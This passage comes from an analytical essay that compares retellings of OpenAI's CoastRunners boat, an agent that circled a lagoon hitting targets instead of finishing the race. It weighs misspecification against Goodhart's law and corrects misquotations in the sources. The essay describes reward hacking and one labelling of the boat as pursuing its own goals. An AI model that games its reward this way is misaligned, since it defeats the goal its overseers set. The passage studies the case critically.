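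The phrase favours misspecification, which is how Krakovna and colleagues use it. Taken literally, though, it would also help the case for Goodhart's law, because shaping adds to an existing reward for the real goal. A score that includes a reward for finishing is more likely to have tracked finishing in the first place. Suppose that finishing the toy course earned a bonus of 3 points. Looping would still be the best policy, with 24 points against 23 for a perfect race. But the correlation between score and finishing would rise from 0.88 to 0.94 among the six ordinary runs, and from −0.88 to zero among the players who cut corners.

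Dharna and colleagues hint at a similar arrangement when they write that the game gives "additional" points for pylons, as if players also earned points in some other way. Broadview Press, by contrast, states that the score rewarded players for hitting targets and not for finishing. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI's, which ruled out only a direct reward for progress round the course. It matches Amodei's memory of the rules and supports calling the case plain misspecification, since, if it is right, nothing in the score depended on the result of the race.

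Krakovna and colleagues also go beyond the evidence when they write that the reward made circling the optimal policy. OpenAI claimed only that the loop outscored any normal completion, and some other route might have scored higher still. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* is more careful. It lists the boat among several examples of unintended behaviour, with the warning that not all of them are optimal for the proxy. The charge that the reward was misspecified doesn't depend on whether circling was optimal.

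### What OpenAI had assumed

OpenAI's researchers assumed that the player's score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Only two of the eight accounts include this assumption, and both change it.

The Broadview Press textbook says the researchers assumed that maximizing the score would indirectly encourage the agent to finish, but OpenAI's own word was "reflect." "Reflect" describes a correlation between two things, while "encourage" describes the effect of acting on one of them. A score can reflect good racing among human players even if training an agent on it encourages something else. The textbook therefore turns an assumption about correlation into one about cause, which makes the case look more like causal Goodhart. It may still be a fair account of what OpenAI hoped for, since the researchers did go on to train an agent on the score.

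When Dharna and colleagues quote the post, OpenAI's "the score the player earned" becomes "the score the agent earned". The change, which looks like an editing slip, affects which runs the assumption covered. A player can be anyone who plays the game, including the people whose scores OpenAI compared with the agent's. If the assumption was about players in general, it may have been true of people and failed only for the trained boat, as Goodhart's law requires. If it was about the agent alone, it was simply a wrong prediction. A reader who relied on the altered quotation would therefore have less reason to look for a relationship that broke down, and more reason to conclude that the case is only misspecification.

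### Whether CoastRunners was an Atari game

Broadview Press describes CoastRunners as an Atari game. Dharna and colleagues do too, and they place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari 2600 games for testing agents. The two accounts may share a source, but it can't be the 2016 post, which doesn't mention Atari.

Calling CoastRunners an Atari game is almost certainly an error, though the claim isn't absurd, because Universe did include Atari games. OpenAI listed those separately from the Flash games that run in a web browser, and reported that its early reinforcement learning experiments included several racing games written in Flash. In its post about the boat, OpenAI called CoastRunners a web game in the description attached to the screenshot, and a browser-games portal carries instructions for a boat race of the same name. The current list of games in the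 Arcade Learning Environment, in Farama Foundation's *Environments*, has more than a hundred entries, including the car-racing game Enduro, but CoastRunners isn't one of them. That list dates from years after the experiment, however.

The error makes little difference to the scoring, but it changes the background. Dharna and colleagues explain that researchers using the Arcade Learning Environment conventionally rewarded agents with the in-game score. If OpenAI had only followed this convention, it might never have considered whether this game's score went with winning, and the case would look less like the breakdown of a trusted measure. But Dharna and colleagues then quote OpenAI's admission that it had made an assumption about the score, which weakens this reading.

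The platform also provides slight evidence about whether the boat was pursuing anything. According to the Farama Foundation, Atari games are deterministic, so an agent can do very well by memorizing a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen, although the environment has options to counter this, such as a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action. A memorized loop would be poor evidence that a boat was steering towards targets. In Universe, agents faced delays that varied from moment to moment, and OpenAI put their average reaction time at about 150 milliseconds over the public internet. A fixed sequence of keystrokes would soon have fallen out of time with the targets. The boat that OpenAI described was therefore probably responding to what was on the screen, which gives some support to those who call it an agent but doesn't make it an adversary.

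The Atari label also hides that Universe let OpenAI record people's games by saving the network traffic between the player and the program. OpenAI planned to release a large set of these recordings. If it obtained the human scores for CoastRunners this way, the data needed to check whether high scorers raced well may once have existed.

### Which comparisons survived

The 2016 post compares the loop's score with those of human players and with the most that a normal run could earn. The second comparison supports the claim of misspecification, but only one of the eight retellings, by Dharna and colleagues, keeps it. Broadview Press tells students that the loop beat human players by 20 percent but leaves out the second comparison, so they can't tell whether the score favoured looping or the human players were just not very good. The other six retellings give no figures.

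Readers who follow the citations may also reach the wrong source. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and others released in June 2016, six months before OpenAI described the boat. OpenAI's post refers to that paper for the general problem, and Dharna and colleagues cite both the paper and the post.

Several retellings also make the run endless. The boat loops "endlessly" in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, and Clark has it circling "in perpetuity". The length of the run affects how badly the reward was misspecified. In the 100-second runs of the toy course, a finishing bonus above 4 points made racing the best policy. If the run never ended, enough circuits of the lagoon would outweigh any fixed bonus, and the boat could always put off collecting it. Broadview Press asks students whether OpenAI could have avoided the exploit by directly rewarding race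 completion. The answer depends on the length of the run and the size of the bonus, and no retelling includes either. The boat's limited lead over human players suggests that the real runs did end.

### Whether the boat wanted to burn

In the 2016 account, the boat got its high score "despite repeatedly catching on fire". In Clark's talk, it set itself on fire "so it could run over the high score barrel again", and was willing to keep doing so as long as it reached its goal of a high score. The fire changed from a drawback of the strategy into a means of scoring. This version favours the adversarial label more than any other, because it describes a party that accepts damage to achieve its own goal.

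Clark was arguing that people should treat modern AI systems as real and mysterious creatures, and that such systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter. A boat that chooses to burn suits that argument better than one that bumps into things on the way to its targets. Clark recalled Amodei saying at the time, "I love this boat", because it explained the safety problem. In a note published with the talk, Clark wrote that the argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are truly self-aware. So "willing" shouldn't be taken as a considered claim about what the boat wanted, and it adds no observation to the 2016 account.

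The AI Incident Database labels the boat in two incompatible ways. One set of labels classifies it as a specification failure. A second, machine-assigned set classifies it as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. That would favour the adversarial type, but the same set gives the timing as "post-deployment", although OpenAI was only running an internal benchmark. The entry also lists OpenAI as both the system's developer and the party it harmed. These labels deserve hardly any weight because they fit a small experiment into categories meant for real-world accidents.

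Other retellings rule out an adversary. In Aibrary's summary, the AI was doing exactly what it was told. Dharna and colleagues explain that people can keep a hierarchy of goals in mind, while algorithms just try to maximize their score. They wanted to show researchers how rewards go wrong, and an agent with its own motives would have distracted from that.

### Who mentions Goodhart's law

None of the eight accounts assigns the boat to a type of Goodhart's law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* and Dharna and colleagues mention the law but don't specify a type. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* comes close. It introduces Goodhart's law, credits Manheim and Garrabrant with four mechanisms behind it, and then lists the boat as an example of "such unintended behavior". The other five don't mention the law.

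The two accounts that do apply Goodhart's law to the boat both use Strathern's slogan, which is easy to apply without asking how well the score had worked as a measure beforehand. *Take Goodhart Seriously* treats specification gaming in general as a manifestation of Goodhart's law. Under that rule the boat automatically counts as a case of the law, and an agent trained on a score that had never had anything to do with winning would count too.

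The paper's own mathematics is more demanding, because it concerns the correlation between proxy and goal among the models that a training process might produce. For CoastRunners, those models would be all the boats that OpenAI's training could have produced, and human players wouldn't count. OpenAI described only one trained boat, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the boat to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimize general-purpose AI. It suggests stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent. This argument fits extremal Goodhart best. On the toy course, the second remedy could work, because a boat that steers badly enough scores higher by racing. It would be harder to argue for such a limit from a case of plain misspecification, where the obvious remedy is to change the reward.

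Dharna and colleagues draw a different lesson from Goodhart's law. They divide reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment lets an agent get round the task. They class the boat as a case of flawed reward, but end by stressing the layout of the course. This emphasis favours misspecification in the broad sense that includes the environment. It also fits the causal account, since moving the targets would stop circling from raising the score. They didn't have to choose between the reward and the environment, because they used the anecdote to warn researchers to examine both.

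Clark didn't mention Goodhart, but told the audience that the boat was no different from a language model optimizing a reward that correlates with being helpful. The comparison assumes that the boat's score was correlated with winning. Goodhart's law requires that correlation, but OpenAI never tested for it.

A writer who doesn't mention Goodhart's law hasn't necessarily rejected it. Krakovna and Kumar classed the boat as extremal Goodhart in 2019. In 2020 they co-wrote, with seven others, a DeepMind post that explained the boat as bad reward shaping and didn't mention Goodhart. Krakovna also co-wrote the 2026 collection, which applies the law to the boat but names no type.
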